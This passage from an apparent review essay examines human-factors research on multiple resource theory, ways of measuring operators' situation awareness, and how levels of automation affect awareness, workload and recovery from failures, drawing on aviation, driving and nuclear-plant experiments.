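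Monitoring also slowed the plain version of the dot task by about 170 milliseconds, so it interfered even without the added difficulty. That difficulty came from making the dots harder to see and did not require more thinking. Micalizzi mentions an earlier study with Wickens that looked for competition with thinking, but its preliminary results were inconclusive. The case that monitoring competes with planning therefore rests more on the 1979 experiment, in which arithmetic disrupted people who were watching an autopilot. Micalizzi and Wickens report the same pattern as Micalizzi's thesis, probably from the same eight students, so their report adds little independent support.

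*The effects of participatory mode and task workload on the detection* reports a contrary result from an experiment with three people. People who steered by hand detected failures better than people who watched an autopilot, and their advantage grew when an additional steering task became more demanding. If steering and watching used separate resources, more steering should have hurt the people who were already steering. Three people are too few to settle the question, but the theory can plausibly explain the result. The extra steering task also requires vision, and people watching the autopilot rely entirely on vision to detect failures. People steering by hand can also notice a change through the effect of their own movements.

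The prediction that manual actions interfere little with monitoring should be limited to actions that need little looking. A supervisor could probably operate a familiar switch by touch without losing track of the display. Typing a route into a small screen is also manual, but it would take the supervisor's eyes and some thought away from monitoring.

### Relieving the busy resource

If operators have several kinds of resource, automation should help most when it reduces demand on the kind in short supply. Researchers, most of them at the University of Central Florida, tested this in 2013 with 60 students who operated a simulated uncrewed ground vehicle. The students did three tasks at once. They drove the vehicle along a set route with a joystick, watched its video feed for armed enemies among soldiers and civilians, and watched a map for icons that appeared, disappeared or moved. Two of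 the three tasks relied heavily on focal vision, while the driving required little action.

One group heard a sound whenever something changed on the map. The sound did not indicate what had changed, so they still had to look and choose the right button. The other group had automatic driving. Each type of automation was on for some periods and off for others.

| | Map changes correctly identified, automation off | Automation on |
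|---|---|---|
| Sound alerts | 43.6% | 64.0% |
| Automatic driving | 44.4% | 47.8% |

The alerts helped far more than the automatic driving did, but they also did part of the map task, because they signalled exactly when to look. The number of enemies people found in the video feed is a better test of whether the alerts freed visual resources, and it did not differ reliably between the two groups. The students who had the alerts also reported more effort and time pressure than those who had automatic driving, and their heartbeats suggested a higher workload. The researchers think the alerts made people try harder by making them aware of changes they had missed.

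Some further support came from periods in which the automation switched on and off as the map task got harder and easier. Judging by heart rate variability, this lowered workload for the group with alerts and raised it for the group with automatic driving, compared with leaving the automation on throughout. But both groups did worse on the map task when the automation switched, even the group whose alerts were meant to help with it.

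The experiment gives designers a good reason to find out which part of a job is overloaded before they automate anything. It is weaker evidence for separate resources because it did not include the opposite case, with hard driving and an easy map. The theory predicts that automatic driving would then have helped more than the alerts. Without that comparison, the experiment cannot rule out that alerts are simply a better aid than automatic driving for someone whose score depends on noticing changes.

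### Limits of the predictions

Wickens intends the model for comparing arrangements of tasks. In the message example, it predicts that speech will interfere less than text, but a score of 4 does not mean that the operator will cope. Nobody has found a single scale of demand that shows when residual capacity runs out.

Overlap in the resources that tasks use matters mainly when the operator has little capacity left. If an operator has plenty, changing written messages to speech may make no visible difference, and we can learn little about overlap from an experiment with only one demanding task.

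Tasks can also interfere for reasons other than competition for resources. People confuse similar material, such as two sets of digits, but they can sometimes do two tasks more easily when both concern features of the same object. A person also cannot look directly at two distant screens at once, so part of the benefit of presenting information as speech may come from sparing eye movements rather than from separate auditory resources. Wickens's *Multiple resources and performance prediction* (2002) lists competition for visual resources as one of three challenges to the model, along with scoring demand and predicting allocation.

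Allocation remains the largest gap for studying supervision. In a laboratory, an experimenter can tell people which task comes first. At work, an interruption or an absorbing problem can take over, as the gear light did on Flight 401, and people may neglect the task that matters most. Sounds can also seize attention. In the message example, a spoken message has a lower interference score than a written one, but the operator can put off reading text until the map needs less attention and can't choose when to hear speech.

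### Bottlenecks and threads

Psychologist Harold Pashler's bottleneck theory puts the main limit at choosing a response. People can take in two signals at once, but they choose their responses one after the other. A driver deciding how to answer a question may see brake lights ahead and still start braking slightly late. Wickens regards this as a version of multiple resource theory in which the resource for choosing responses is so scarce that it can support only one demanding task at a time.

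The two theories make different predictions about two easy, dissimilar tasks that require a choice at the same instant. If a bottleneck exists, the tasks can delay each other even though the person has capacity to spare. Wickens's formula would give the pair a low interference score. The delay matters a good deal when someone must brake or take over control at once, but less when a supervisor can answer a message a second later. For that supervisor, the competition between reading, remembering and planning over several minutes is probably more important.

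Researchers build computer simulations of the mind to predict when such delays occur. Meyer and Kieras (1997), in *Precis to A Practical Unified Theory of Cognition and Action*, draw lessons from EPIC, a system for simulating how people perform several tasks. Threaded cognition, which Dario Salvucci and Niels Taatgen published in 2008, treats each task as a thread of small steps. Vision, memory and the hands each serve one thread at a time, while other threads wait for it to finish. Wickens notes that EPIC and threaded cognition both use the idea of multiple resources to explain interference in perception.

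A simulation has the advantage of predicting when tasks interfere. In the message example, a threaded model could treat the operator's eyes as busy with a sentence for two seconds and predict that the operator won't notice a vehicle turning in that time until they look back at the map. This requires a modeler to write out every step of both tasks and decide how the operator switches between them. The formula needs only a few ratings, so a designer can use it before the displays exist.

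## Whether awareness and task work compete, and how awareness is measured

Adams and Pew, in *Situational Awareness in the Commercial Aircraft Cockpit*, describe awareness as something pilots must keep constructing, using mental resources they also need for flying. Endsley's theory makes much the same claim. The obvious test is to give people an extra task and see whether they know less about the situation. But this requires a measure of awareness that doesn't change merely because the person is busier, and none of the usual measures fully meets that requirement.

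### Stopping the simulation

Endsley devised SAGAT, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique. The researcher stops a simulation at a moment the operator can't predict, blanks the displays and asks questions, such as where the other aircraft are or what the altitude is. The researcher compares the answers with the true state of the simulation. If a researcher could have used SAGAT on Flight 401 half a minute before impact, the first officer would presumably have given the altitude as 2,000 feet, about 1,100 feet too high.

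SAGAT may partly test memory, because the operator has nothing to look at while answering. Endsley tested this on experienced fighter pilots in simulated combat. Their errors hardly increased even when they waited six minutes to answer, and stopping the mission up to three times did not affect their kills or losses. In a 1995 article on measurement, Endsley concluded from two studies that the questions do not disturb normal behaviour and that the limits of human memory do not impair the answers.

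The six minutes need explaining, because in laboratory experiments people lose items from working memory within seconds unless they rehearse them. Endsley thought that her pilots had stored a meaningful tactical picture in long-term memory. Fracker (1991), in *Measures of Situation Awareness*, a review for the US Air Force, pointed out that this explanation creates a different problem. A pilot who knows how pairs of enemy aircraft usually fly could work out where the second one must be when asked, without having thought about it before the freeze. His SAGAT score would then reflect awareness he did not have while flying. Such inferences might also hide the effect of an extra task on an experienced operator.

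The questions can also change what people attend to. A pilot asked about fuel is likely to watch it more closely afterwards. Fracker's solution was to end the mission after one freeze and never use the same pilot again, but he admitted this might be impractical because few pilots are available. Nguyen, Lim and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Review of Situation Awareness Assessment Approaches in Aviation Environments* that freezes are also hard to arrange in real operations, particularly with several people in different places.

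### Asking while the task continues

The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) measures awareness while the displays stay on and the task continues. A researcher might ask an air traffic controller which of two aircraft will reach a crossing point first, and time the answer. The controller can check the displays before answering. Someone who already knows can answer at once, someone who knows where to look takes slightly longer, and someone who has lost track has to search. Under SPAM, knowing where to find information counts as part of awareness, which seems reasonable for operators who normally have their displays in front of them.

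But each question is also an extra task. The controller has to listen to it, find the answer and reply, which uses some of the same perception and thought as monitoring. In an experiment that already adds a second task, SPAM adds a third. A slow answer could mean that the controller knows less or is just busier.

SPAM deals with part of this problem by first signalling that a question is waiting. The time the controller takes to accept the question is taken as a measure of workload. Timing of the answer starts only then, so the response time excludes the wait for a free moment. But a controller who accepts the question while still thinking about something else may answer slowly even if he knows the situation well.

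Nguyen and colleagues add that the questions can bias the results by directing people to the relevant information. A question about altitude during the last minute of Flight 401 would have revealed that the crew had lost track of it, but might also have made them look at the altimeter and save the aircraft.

### Asking people to rate themselves

SART, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, asks people to rate their own awareness after a trial. Its developer, Taylor, began with 44 possible dimensions of awareness and used a statistical analysis to reduce them to three main ones. These are the demand on a person's attention, the attention they can supply, and their understanding of the situation. Researchers usually combine the ratings as follows:

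awareness = understanding − (demand − supply)

If each rating runs from 1 to 7, the total can range from −5 to 13. Suppose an operator rates her understanding at 6, her supply of attention at 5 and the demand at 2, for a total of 9. If a second task raises the demand rating to 4 and changes nothing else, the total falls to 7, although she reports understanding the situation as well as before. A lower SART total under load may therefore reflect only the higher demand.

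Researchers could avoid much of this problem by reporting the ratings separately. Fracker describes two experiments in which Taylor found correlations below 0.14 between understanding and demand, so people don't seem to treat them as the same thing.

Separate ratings would still depend on people knowing what they have missed. Fracker cites a 1990 test by Ward and Hassoun, in which pilots used three versions of a head-up display to recover from unusual attitudes. The version rated best for awareness also had the highest percentage of recoveries that ended with pilots upside down while believing they were upright. Nguyen and colleagues add that people tend to rate their awareness as good when a trial has gone well, and forget the periods when it was poor.

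### What reviews of the measures found

Endsley compared SAGAT and SPAM in a meta-analysis of 243 studies, first published in 2019. She found that SAGAT detected differences in awareness better, and that SPAM was more likely to disturb the task and to confound awareness with workload. The two predicted performance about equally well.

Endsley was evaluating a method she had invented, so checks by others are useful. In 2020, Bakdash and colleagues criticised her for filtering results by statistical significance, which makes effects look larger than they are. In a study of 32 people, for example, a correlation usually has to reach about 0.35 to be significant. If the true correlation is 0.2, averaging only the significant positive results will give a figure well above 0.2, however many studies there are.

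In *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), Moens and colleagues combined 14 systematic reviews covering more than 477 studies and 38 measures. They found limited evidence of reliability and validity for most of the measures. SAGAT had the most extensive evidence of validity, and they suggest it as the current best practice, although the reviews also raised concerns about its usability. Part of its advantage may be that researchers have studied it more. A review of reviews also can't correct every bias in the underlying studies.

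Physiological measures might eventually track awareness without interrupting anyone. In *Physiological measurement of situation awareness*, Festa, Kim and colleagues (2025), including Endsley, tested EEG, which records electrical activity in the brain, with 29 people, and fNIRS, which uses near-infrared light to track blood oxygen, with 24. Mental effort can affect both signals, so these methods also have to distinguish greater awareness from greater effort.

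### Experiments that add more to watch or do

Fracker describes a 1988 experiment by Kibbe in which people monitored a radar warning receiver, either as their only task or while also doing a tracking task. Afterwards they placed the threats they remembered on a timeline of the flight. The tracking task did not make their placements less accurate, but they underestimated the number of threats with the tracking task and overestimated it without.

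The timeline result might mean that tracking did not compete with awareness, but Fracker offers three other explanations. People may have had better awareness without the tracking task and forgotten the difference by the time they answered. They may have given tracking only the attention they had left over, or they may have worked harder to keep up. Kibbe measured neither mental workload nor how well people tracked when it was their only task, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

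In Fracker's own experiments, people who were not pilots controlled an aircraft while watching friendly, enemy and neutral aircraft on a screen. When the simulation froze, one aircraft disappeared, and they had to show where it had been or say which side it was on. They did worse on both questions when there were more enemy aircraft. This supports the idea that attention is limited, but it doesn't show that other work takes attention away from awareness, because adding aircraft also gives people more to know.

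Fracker ran a better test of competition by giving people an additional display to monitor. This did not affect their answers, and he could not explain why. On Endsley's account, people may have had capacity to spare, or they may have protected their awareness at the expense of something else. Fracker's comparison of conditions gave some sign of such protection. In conditions where awareness was poorer, people also failed more often to avoid threats on the ground, perhaps because they were diverting effort from this to keeping track of the aircraft. But awareness and avoidance were only weakly correlated within each condition, so this explanation is uncertain.

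Endsley and Rodgers' study of air traffic controllers has a similar limitation. They found that higher workload went with poorer awareness on several of their questions, but busier traffic means more aircraft to remember as well as more work. Since the controllers only watched, the study also provides little evidence of how giving instructions competes with keeping track of aircraft.

### Separating shared resources from looking away

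To show that tasks compete for mental resources and not just for the eyes, researchers need an extra task that leaves people free to keep looking at the situation.

Johannsdottir, Herdman and LeFevre (2005), in *The Role of Working Memory in Maintaining Situation Awareness*, had people track an object and periodically either predict where it would be or search for it. At the same time, participants did one of four tasks, each loading a different part of working memory: verbal, visual, spatial, or the central executive, which controls attention. The researchers concluded from the pattern of interference that prediction relied on verbal working memory and search on spatial working memory.

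The finding about prediction is surprising because predicting an object's position would probably count as a spatial task under Wickens's distinction between spatial and verbal tasks. People may instead have counted or talked themselves through the movement. If so, a designer can't tell which kind of memory a supervisor will use just from what the supervisor has to predict.

Johannsdottir and Herdman tested this in a driving simulator in 2010. People drove while monitoring surrounding traffic and doing a task that loaded either visuospatial working memory or phonological working memory, which holds the sounds of words. At the end of each trial, they recalled where the other vehicles were in relation to their own. The visuospatial task impaired recall of vehicles ahead, while the phonological task impaired recall of vehicles behind. A second experiment with different loading tasks found the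 same pattern.

This is the strongest evidence here that the tasks share mental resources. Even the visuospatial task let drivers keep their eyes on the road, so looking at another display cannot explain the result. A difference in difficulty cannot explain it either, because each task impaired awareness of a different part of the traffic more than the other task did. Drivers see vehicles behind them mainly in brief glances at the mirrors, so they may remember those vehicles in words, such as "truck on the left", while keeping a more continuous spatial picture of the road ahead. That would explain the pattern, although the experiment did not test it directly.

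Because the drivers reported the traffic from memory, the loading tasks may have weakened their ability to remember vehicles' positions until the end of the trial without affecting what they knew as they drove. Researchers could check this by testing whether the same tasks also affect drivers' decisions about changing lanes. Conversation is a more practical case, and *Effects of Conversation on Situation Awareness and Working Memory in Simulated Driving* takes the difference between front and rear traffic as a reason to ask whether talking impairs awareness by using up working memory.

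*A Validation Study and Investigation of Individual Differences* (1996) reports that, among people taking a driving test on a personal computer, those with better working memory also tended to have better awareness. But awareness also correlated with psychomotor ability, so some of the people may have been better at the whole test.

### Remote assistance for automated vehicles

Schrank, Walocha and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance*, tested a job closer to supervising automation. Their 34 participants, most of them men, had the engineering qualifications that German law requires for supervising highly automated vehicles. When a simulated shuttle bus met a problem, it sent a request for help, and the participants cleared it to drive through a puddle, marked a path around a parked vehicle, or chose a new route past a road closure.

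For some trials they also did an n-back task. They heard a digit every five seconds and said whether it matched the previous digit (1-back) or the one before that (2-back). The digits appeared on a separate tablet too, but the participants had instructions to listen rather than look, and the experimenter checked that they did. The helping task had priority. Averaged over the three problems, the results were as follows:

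| | No extra task | 1-back | 2-back |
|---|---|---|---|
| SART total (−5 to 13) | 7.6 | 7.1 | 6.0 |
| Workload rating (1 to 21) | 6.5 | 8.7 | 10.3 |
| Seconds to accept a request | 7.0 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| Seconds to resolve it | 43.5 | 40.6 | 47.4 |

The SART total was 1.65 points lower with the 2-back task than with no extra task. The effect size was large, at 0.457, meaning that the extra task accounted for about 46% of the variation left after allowing for stable differences between people and for the other factors. The smaller drop with the 1-back task was not statistically significant.

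Looking away is unlikely to explain the drop in the SART total, because the digits were spoken. But Schrank and colleagues did not ask participants any factual questions about the traffic, and a higher demand rating lowers the SART total. On a separate workload questionnaire, the average rose by about 18% of the scale. If the SART demand rating rose by the same share of its scale, that alone would have lowered the total by about 1.1 points, roughly two thirds of the drop. The individual SART ratings would show whether participants also thought they understood less.

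Participants always handled the requests without the n-back task first, so practice may explain why they resolved requests slightly faster with 1-back than with no extra task, although that difference was not significant. They were significantly slower with 2-back than with 1-back. This is better evidence of interference, because Schrank and colleagues balanced the order of those two conditions. Schrank and colleagues explain the interference with multiple resource theory, but they describe both tasks as drawing on one pool of resources, which is closer to Kahneman's earlier model.

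The experiment gives good evidence that a demanding memory task slows remote assistance and makes people feel busier, but weaker evidence that it reduces how much they know about the situation.

### Is loss of awareness only a label?

In 1995, John Flach warned that explanations based on situation awareness can be circular. An investigator attributes an operator's mistake to a loss of awareness, then cites the mistake as evidence of that loss. Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel extended this criticism in 2004. They called concepts such as situation awareness and complacency "folk models", which replace one broad label with another, are hard to disprove, and are easy to apply to almost any accident.

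Accident statistics are especially open to this criticism. The two airliner crashes are somewhat better cases because the voice recordings show some of what the crews believed. The first officer's question about 2,000 feet is evidence, independent of the crash, that he had the wrong altitude in mind.

Researchers can build the same circularity into a measure. Fracker describes a way to infer awareness from when pilots fire their weapons. Pilots score a hit if they fire when an enemy is within range, and a false alarm if they fire when none is. Combining hits and false alarms gives a score for how well pilots can tell whether an enemy is within range. In Fracker's experiments this score fell as the number of enemy aircraft rose, as one would expect of awareness. The score also correlated strongly with the number of kills, but Fracker called that result uninformative because he had used the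 kills to calculate the score.

Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Wickens defended the concept of situation awareness in 2008. They argued that it differs from attention, memory, workload and decision making, and that researchers can check what an operator believes against the actual situation. They also accepted that such concepts must predict performance and lead to testable design recommendations. Endsley defends the concept in a similar way. SAGAT scores people's answers separately from their task performance.

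This is a good reply to the charge of circularity when someone asked the questions before knowing the outcome. It doesn't help an investigator who has only the wreckage and a record of control movements. It also doesn't show that awareness affects performance, which requires evidence that people who give better answers also do the job better.

### How well awareness predicts performance

Fracker found small correlations between people's answers about the aircraft and their probability of destroying an enemy once they had engaged it. But his measures were inconsistent from one day to the next, and chance variation hides real relationships. Even if awareness and success were perfectly related, we would not expect the measured correlation to exceed the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. Fracker estimated reliability from the same people's results on consecutive days,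 and for kills it was 0.48.

| Measure of awareness | Reliability | Correlation with kills | Largest correlation to expect, in either direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in locating the aircraft | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| Accuracy in identifying its side | 0.49 | 0.10 | 0.48 |
| Time taken to identify its side | 0.54 | −0.29 | 0.51 |

The questions about location were so unreliable that they provide almost no evidence either way. Unreliability is a less convincing explanation for the result on the identity questions, which were reliable enough to allow a correlation much larger than 0.10. People who answered the identity questions faster did get more kills, but they may have had better awareness or may just have been quick at everything. The same ambiguity could affect SPAM, because it relies on response times.

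Later results are more favourable. In the 1996 driving research, scores on the computer test of awareness predicted how well people drove in a more realistic simulator. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies published between 2000 and 2024, found a moderate positive association between awareness and task performance.

Bakdash and colleagues tested how well awareness predicts performance in a separate meta-analysis. They also found a positive relationship on average, but it was modest and varied a good deal between studies, and they concluded that the evidence for strong claims about awareness was limited. The two reviews differ more in how much confidence they place in the relationship than in its direction. A correlation doesn't show that awareness caused the better performance, since skill or an easier task could improve both.

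Endsley can reasonably say that her model predicts a modest correlation between awareness and performance, because performing well also requires making a sound decision and carrying it out. Fracker adds that the choice of participants can hide a relationship. Beginners may know what is happening and still respond badly, while experts may be too similar to one another to reveal the effect of differences in awareness. But researchers could use these explanations to excuse almost any weak result unless they say in advance where the relationship should be strong. For example, it should be stronger when an operator only has to notice a failure and press a familiar button than when the operator also has to choose between several difficult repairs.

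A display that improves SAGAT scores may not improve performance, so designers need to test separately whether operators using it notice failures sooner and respond better.

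## How automation changes what the operator knows

Automating a task sometimes improves the operator's situation awareness, but it can also lower awareness and workload together. If awareness and task work compete for the same mental resources, automation should improve awareness, because the operator has less to do and more capacity left for assessing the situation. Such competition alone does not predict that awareness would fall along with workload.

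The simple account omits that people assess a situation partly in order to do their work. A pilot who holds altitude by hand reads the altimeter every few seconds because she needs the number to decide how to move the controls. When an autopilot holds the altitude, she no longer needs the number for anything she is doing. Reading the altimeter becomes a separate task, and usually nothing goes wrong if she skips it. She has more residual capacity than before but less reason to use it to monitor altitude. She may leave that capacity unused or give it to another task, as the crew of Flight 401 did when they focused on a landing-gear light.

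After automation has been doing a task for some time, people detect failures more slowly and take over less well. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop performance problem. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, give the example of a Boeing 747 over the Pacific that gradually lost power in one engine. The autopilot compensated, so the pilots did not realise what was happening until it stopped compensating. The aircraft fell thousands of feet before they recovered it.

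### Vigilance, passive processing and feedback

Endsley attributes the loss of awareness to reduced vigilance, a change from active to passive processing, and changes in the feedback people get from the system.

Operators may become less vigilant, checking a machine less because their attention fades over a long watch or because the machine has worked so well that they trust it. Kaber and Endsley cite the 1987 crash of an MD-80 at Detroit, which killed all but one of those on board. The crew tried to take off with the flaps and slats wrongly set. They had relied on an automatic warning, which failed to sound, and had not checked the settings themselves.

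Passive processing can lower awareness even when people look carefully. Someone choosing a route has to compare distances and think about what might go wrong on each road, while someone checking a computer's choice can stop as soon as it seems reasonable. Checking takes less mental work, and it skips the comparisons that would have given the person an understanding of the alternatives. Passive processing is therefore the most direct explanation of how workload and awareness can fall together. In 1978 the psychologists Norman Slamecka and Peter Graf found a similar effect in memory. People remembered words better if they had produced them than if they had only read them.

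Automation can remove feedback that would alert the operator to a problem. A pilot flying the 747 by hand would have had to keep it straight as the engine failed, and would have felt the problem through the controls. With the autopilot flying, the pilots had to find the problem on their instruments. Spare mental capacity is little help if the information never reaches the operator, although a good display can replace some of the lost feedback.

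Endsley thinks automation can also improve awareness. Automation that gathers and combines information frees the operator's working memory and still leaves the decision to the operator. On the DC-8 at Portland, for example, a display could have converted the fuel quantity into minutes of flying time. The captain would still have had to decide when to turn back, but he would not have had to calculate how long the fuel would last. Endsley has since drawn a similar contrast in cars. She links systems that take over continuous control, such as steering, to new accidents, and cites evidence that systems meant to improve the driver's awareness are beneficial.

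### The navigation experiment

Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, tested these ideas with a simulated car navigation task. An expert system, a program that applies stored rules to a problem, could help people choose between options. Its authority differed across five conditions:

| Condition | Who made the choice |
|---|---|
| Manual | The person, without advice |
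| Decision support | The person, with a recommendation from the system |
| Consent | The system, if the person agreed |
| Veto | The system, unless the person objected |
| Full automation | The system alone |

The expert system then failed, and people had to make the choices themselves. They took longer to decide after full automation than after working manually. Comprehension of the situation was best among people who had worked manually, worst under full automation, and generally in between when the person and the system shared the choice. Their workload ratings did not differ reliably.

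People working with automation reported the basic facts about as well as those working manually, but they understood less of what the facts meant for the decision. Endsley and Kiris thought passive processing was the most likely cause, because inattention or information hidden by the automation should have made people worse at reporting the basic facts too.

The experiment is good evidence that people can see the relevant information without understanding it, but weaker evidence that poor understanding caused the slow decisions. Full automation could have caused both the poor understanding and the slow decisions, since it also left people without recent practice at making choices.

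### Ten levels of automation

Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, varied automation more finely and got a different result for awareness. Kaber and Endsley had described the experiment in 1997. Thirty students watched coloured boxes of different sizes move towards the centre of a screen at different speeds, and had to select and clear each box before it arrived. They received rewards for boxes they cleared, penalties for boxes that reached the centre, and nothing for clearing a box partway. There were always more boxes than anyone could clear, so the students had to plan which ones to give up.

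The experiment used the ten levels of Endsley's scale. The person did all the monitoring under manual control, the computer did all of it under full automation, and they shared it at the other eight levels.

| Level | Generates options | Selects | Carries out | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | Person | Person | Person | Poorer |
| 2. Action support | Person | Person | Both | Poorer |
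| 3. Batch processing | Person | Person | Computer | Poorer |
| 4. Shared control | Both | Person | Both | Poorer |
| 5. Decision support | Both | Person | Computer | Poorer |
| 6. Blended decision making | Both | Both | Computer | Better |
| 7. Rigid system | Computer | Person | Computer | Poorer |
| 8. Automated decision making | Both | Computer | Computer | Better |
| 9. Supervisory control | Computer | Computer | Computer | Better |
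| 10. Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Better |

Each student did four ten-minute trials. In two of them the simulation froze three times for SAGAT questions. In the other two, the automation stopped three times at random moments and the student worked by hand for a minute.

Students dealt with the most boxes at levels 2 and 3, where they planned and the computer helped only to carry out the plan. The fewest boxes reached the centre at levels 7 and 8. A designer using these results to choose the best level would therefore first have to decide whether speed or missing fewer boxes mattered more.

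After the automation stopped, students who had been working at level 3 or 8 recovered more slowly and cleared fewer boxes. Both levels let them queue boxes for the computer to process, which Kaber and Endsley think drew their attention to future boxes and away from what was happening at the time. Students recovered better when they had helped clear the boxes.

Awareness differed reliably only on the questions about comprehension, such as which boxes had priority and how far along they were. Students understood the situation better when the computer chose the option or helped choose it. That seems to contradict the navigation experiment, in which automating the choice lowered comprehension.

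Workload may explain the difference. The boxes came faster than anyone could deal with them, so students who also had to choose between plans probably had too little capacity left to understand the display. Endsley and Kaber found lower workload when the computer did the selecting, which fits this explanation. In the navigation experiment, workload hardly changed, so automation had little workload to relieve, and people lost the understanding that came from making choices. If this is right, automating a decision should improve awareness when the operator is overloaded and reduce it when the operator has capacity to spare. Neither experiment varied the load to test this.

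Level 8 also counts against the idea that awareness governs recovery, because students at that level understood the situation relatively well but still recovered slowly. SAGAT may not have measured the knowledge they needed to take over. There were also few awareness trials. If thirty students did two each, the ten levels had an average of six trials each.

### What happens as the degree of automation rises

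In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey combined 18 experiments to look for a general pattern. They expected a higher degree of automation to help while it worked and hurt when it failed. They called this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

Few of the original papers reported how large their effects were, so Onnasch and colleagues used rankings. For each experiment, they ranked the conditions from least to most automated, then ranked them by result, counting conditions as tied if the difference between them was not statistically significant. They used Kendall's tau to measure how well the two rankings agreed, from −1 (more automation always went with a lower result) to +1 (always a higher one), and averaged it across the experiments.

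| Outcome | Average tau | Experiments where it rose with automation | No clear change | Fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while automation worked | +0.51 | 12 | 3 | 1 |
| Performance by hand after failure | −0.34 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Performance on a second task while automation worked | +0.29 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Self-rated workload | −0.24 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 | 2 | 4 | 5 |

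The average effects were all in the expected direction. The benefit of automation while it worked was the most consistent result, and the results for situation awareness were much more mixed.

This method gives some information about how often an effect appears but very little about its size. Suppose an experiment compares three degrees of automation, and people do significantly better with the highest than with the other two, which do not differ significantly. Tau is then 0.82, whether the improvement was 2% or 50%. A designer therefore can't use these averages to judge whether faster routine work is worth slower recovery from a failure.

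"No clear change" can also mean that an experiment was too small to detect one. Endsley has pointed out that an experiment by Cummings and Mitchell had only three people in each condition. That experiment counts as a zero in the awareness average, with the same weight as much larger ones.

The workload result is weaker than Onnasch and colleagues suggest. They report a probability of 0.056 that chance alone would produce it, but the test statistic they give, −1.28 from 12 experiments, corresponds to about 0.11. They also count the coloured-boxes experiment as a strong rise in workload with automation, which is hard to reconcile with Endsley and Kaber's own report of lower workload when the computer selected the options. If that experiment had counted as an equally strong fall, the average would have been about −0.38 and statistically significant, so the conclusion depends on how one experiment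 is classified and needs more evidence.

The awareness figure has a different problem because Onnasch and colleagues combined direct measures such as SAGAT with mistakes they took as signs of poor awareness, such as following wrong advice or failing to act when the automation gave no warning. This repeats the circular reasoning that Flach and Dekker criticized.

Seven of the experiments measured both awareness and performance after failure. In three, including the navigation experiment, both fell as automation increased. In another three, neither fell. In the seventh (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2011), performance after failure got worse but awareness showed no clear change. The two measures therefore agreed in six of the seven experiments, as we would expect if loss of awareness makes recovery harder. But this is a small number of experiments, and they differed in many other ways.

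Onnasch and colleagues also looked for where the losses become marked, and thought it was where automation moves from analysing information to selecting actions. In six experiments that compared systems on either side of this boundary, tau averaged +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after failure.

This agrees with Endsley's view that automation that integrates information can help awareness. A person who receives a diagnosis still has to work out what to do, and may learn a good deal from doing so. But only two of the six experiments measured performance after failure, and Onnasch and Manzey co-authored both. The figure of −0.90 is therefore promising, but it comes from one group of researchers rather than many laboratories.

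The two approaches lead to somewhat different advice. Endsley and Kiris favoured intermediate levels of automation, which keep people involved. Onnasch and colleagues found that each increase in automation, even at low levels, seemed to add some risk along with its benefits. Where recovery from failure is a serious concern, they recommend that people keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions. This still allows plenty of automation, but the designer has to accept some loss of routine performance.

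### Whether the pattern holds for professional crews

Most participants in these experiments were students, many of them doing simple tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the predictions in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. Eight licensed crews of three worked through procedures for a pressure-relief system, either manually or with one of three degrees of computer assistance. In every scenario a valve stayed open when it should have closed.

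Awareness rose with the degree of automation, contrary to the prediction. Workload did not fall as expected, and crews with more automation handled the valve no worse. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers should be cautious about applying results from simple tasks to complex work.

Jamieson and Skraaning had already been arguing with Kaber about levels of automation. In 2018, Kaber wrote that frameworks of these levels needed better descriptions of how people respond to each one, and he outlined how to provide them for automated cars. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning doubted that the existing data could support design decisions in complex workplaces at all, and they were prepared to give up the frameworks. In their talk *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), they traced their disillusionment to a series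 of simulator studies that began in the late 1990s.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, raised five objections to the nuclear experiment. The most basic is that the valve failed while the computerised procedures kept working. Working procedures should help crews manage a fault rather than hinder them, so the experiment may not have tested what happens when automation fails. Endsley largely agrees with Wickens and colleagues on other points, but she thinks the valve failure was representative of many real automation failures.

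If only faults in the aid itself count as failures, the lumberjack effect has little bearing on a crew using a working aid to manage a broken plant, which may be much of what such aids are for. If faults in the plant count too, the effect applies to more situations, and the nuclear experiment is a more serious challenge to it.

Wickens and colleagues also object to the measure of awareness, in which operators rated the importance of eight plant parameters at the end of each scenario. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Endsley adds that by the end of a scenario, crews may have worked out what they had not understood when the fault began. These objections are strong because the reported rise in awareness depends entirely on this measure.

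With only eight crews, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate loss of performance after the valve failed. It also did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine work and failures. The crews reported more out-of-the-loop problems at higher degrees of automation, but Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight because the performance measures did not show the same pattern. The small number of crews weakens this reason, since the experiment could have missed a change in performance. Endsley also suspects that after the first scenario the crews expected a fault, which would have made the later scenarios easier.

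These are good reasons not to treat the experiment as a refutation, but they do not show that the lumberjack effect occurs among professional crews, and Wickens and colleagues accept that the question remains open. Endsley thinks accidents provide some of the missing evidence. She classed 58% of the 26 automation-related aircraft accidents and incidents in a list compiled by Gawron as involving out-of-the-loop or awareness problems. These cases show that experienced crews can lose track of automation in real work. But like her earlier accident review, the list leaves out uneventful flights, so it cannot show whether this happens more with a higher degree of automation.

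Another explanation from Endsley is that a high degree of automation can free mental capacity, which people may at first use to take in more information. She argues that this benefit disappears when they have other tasks, because their attention goes elsewhere. The nuclear crews had no competing tasks, so she would not be surprised if their awareness did rise.

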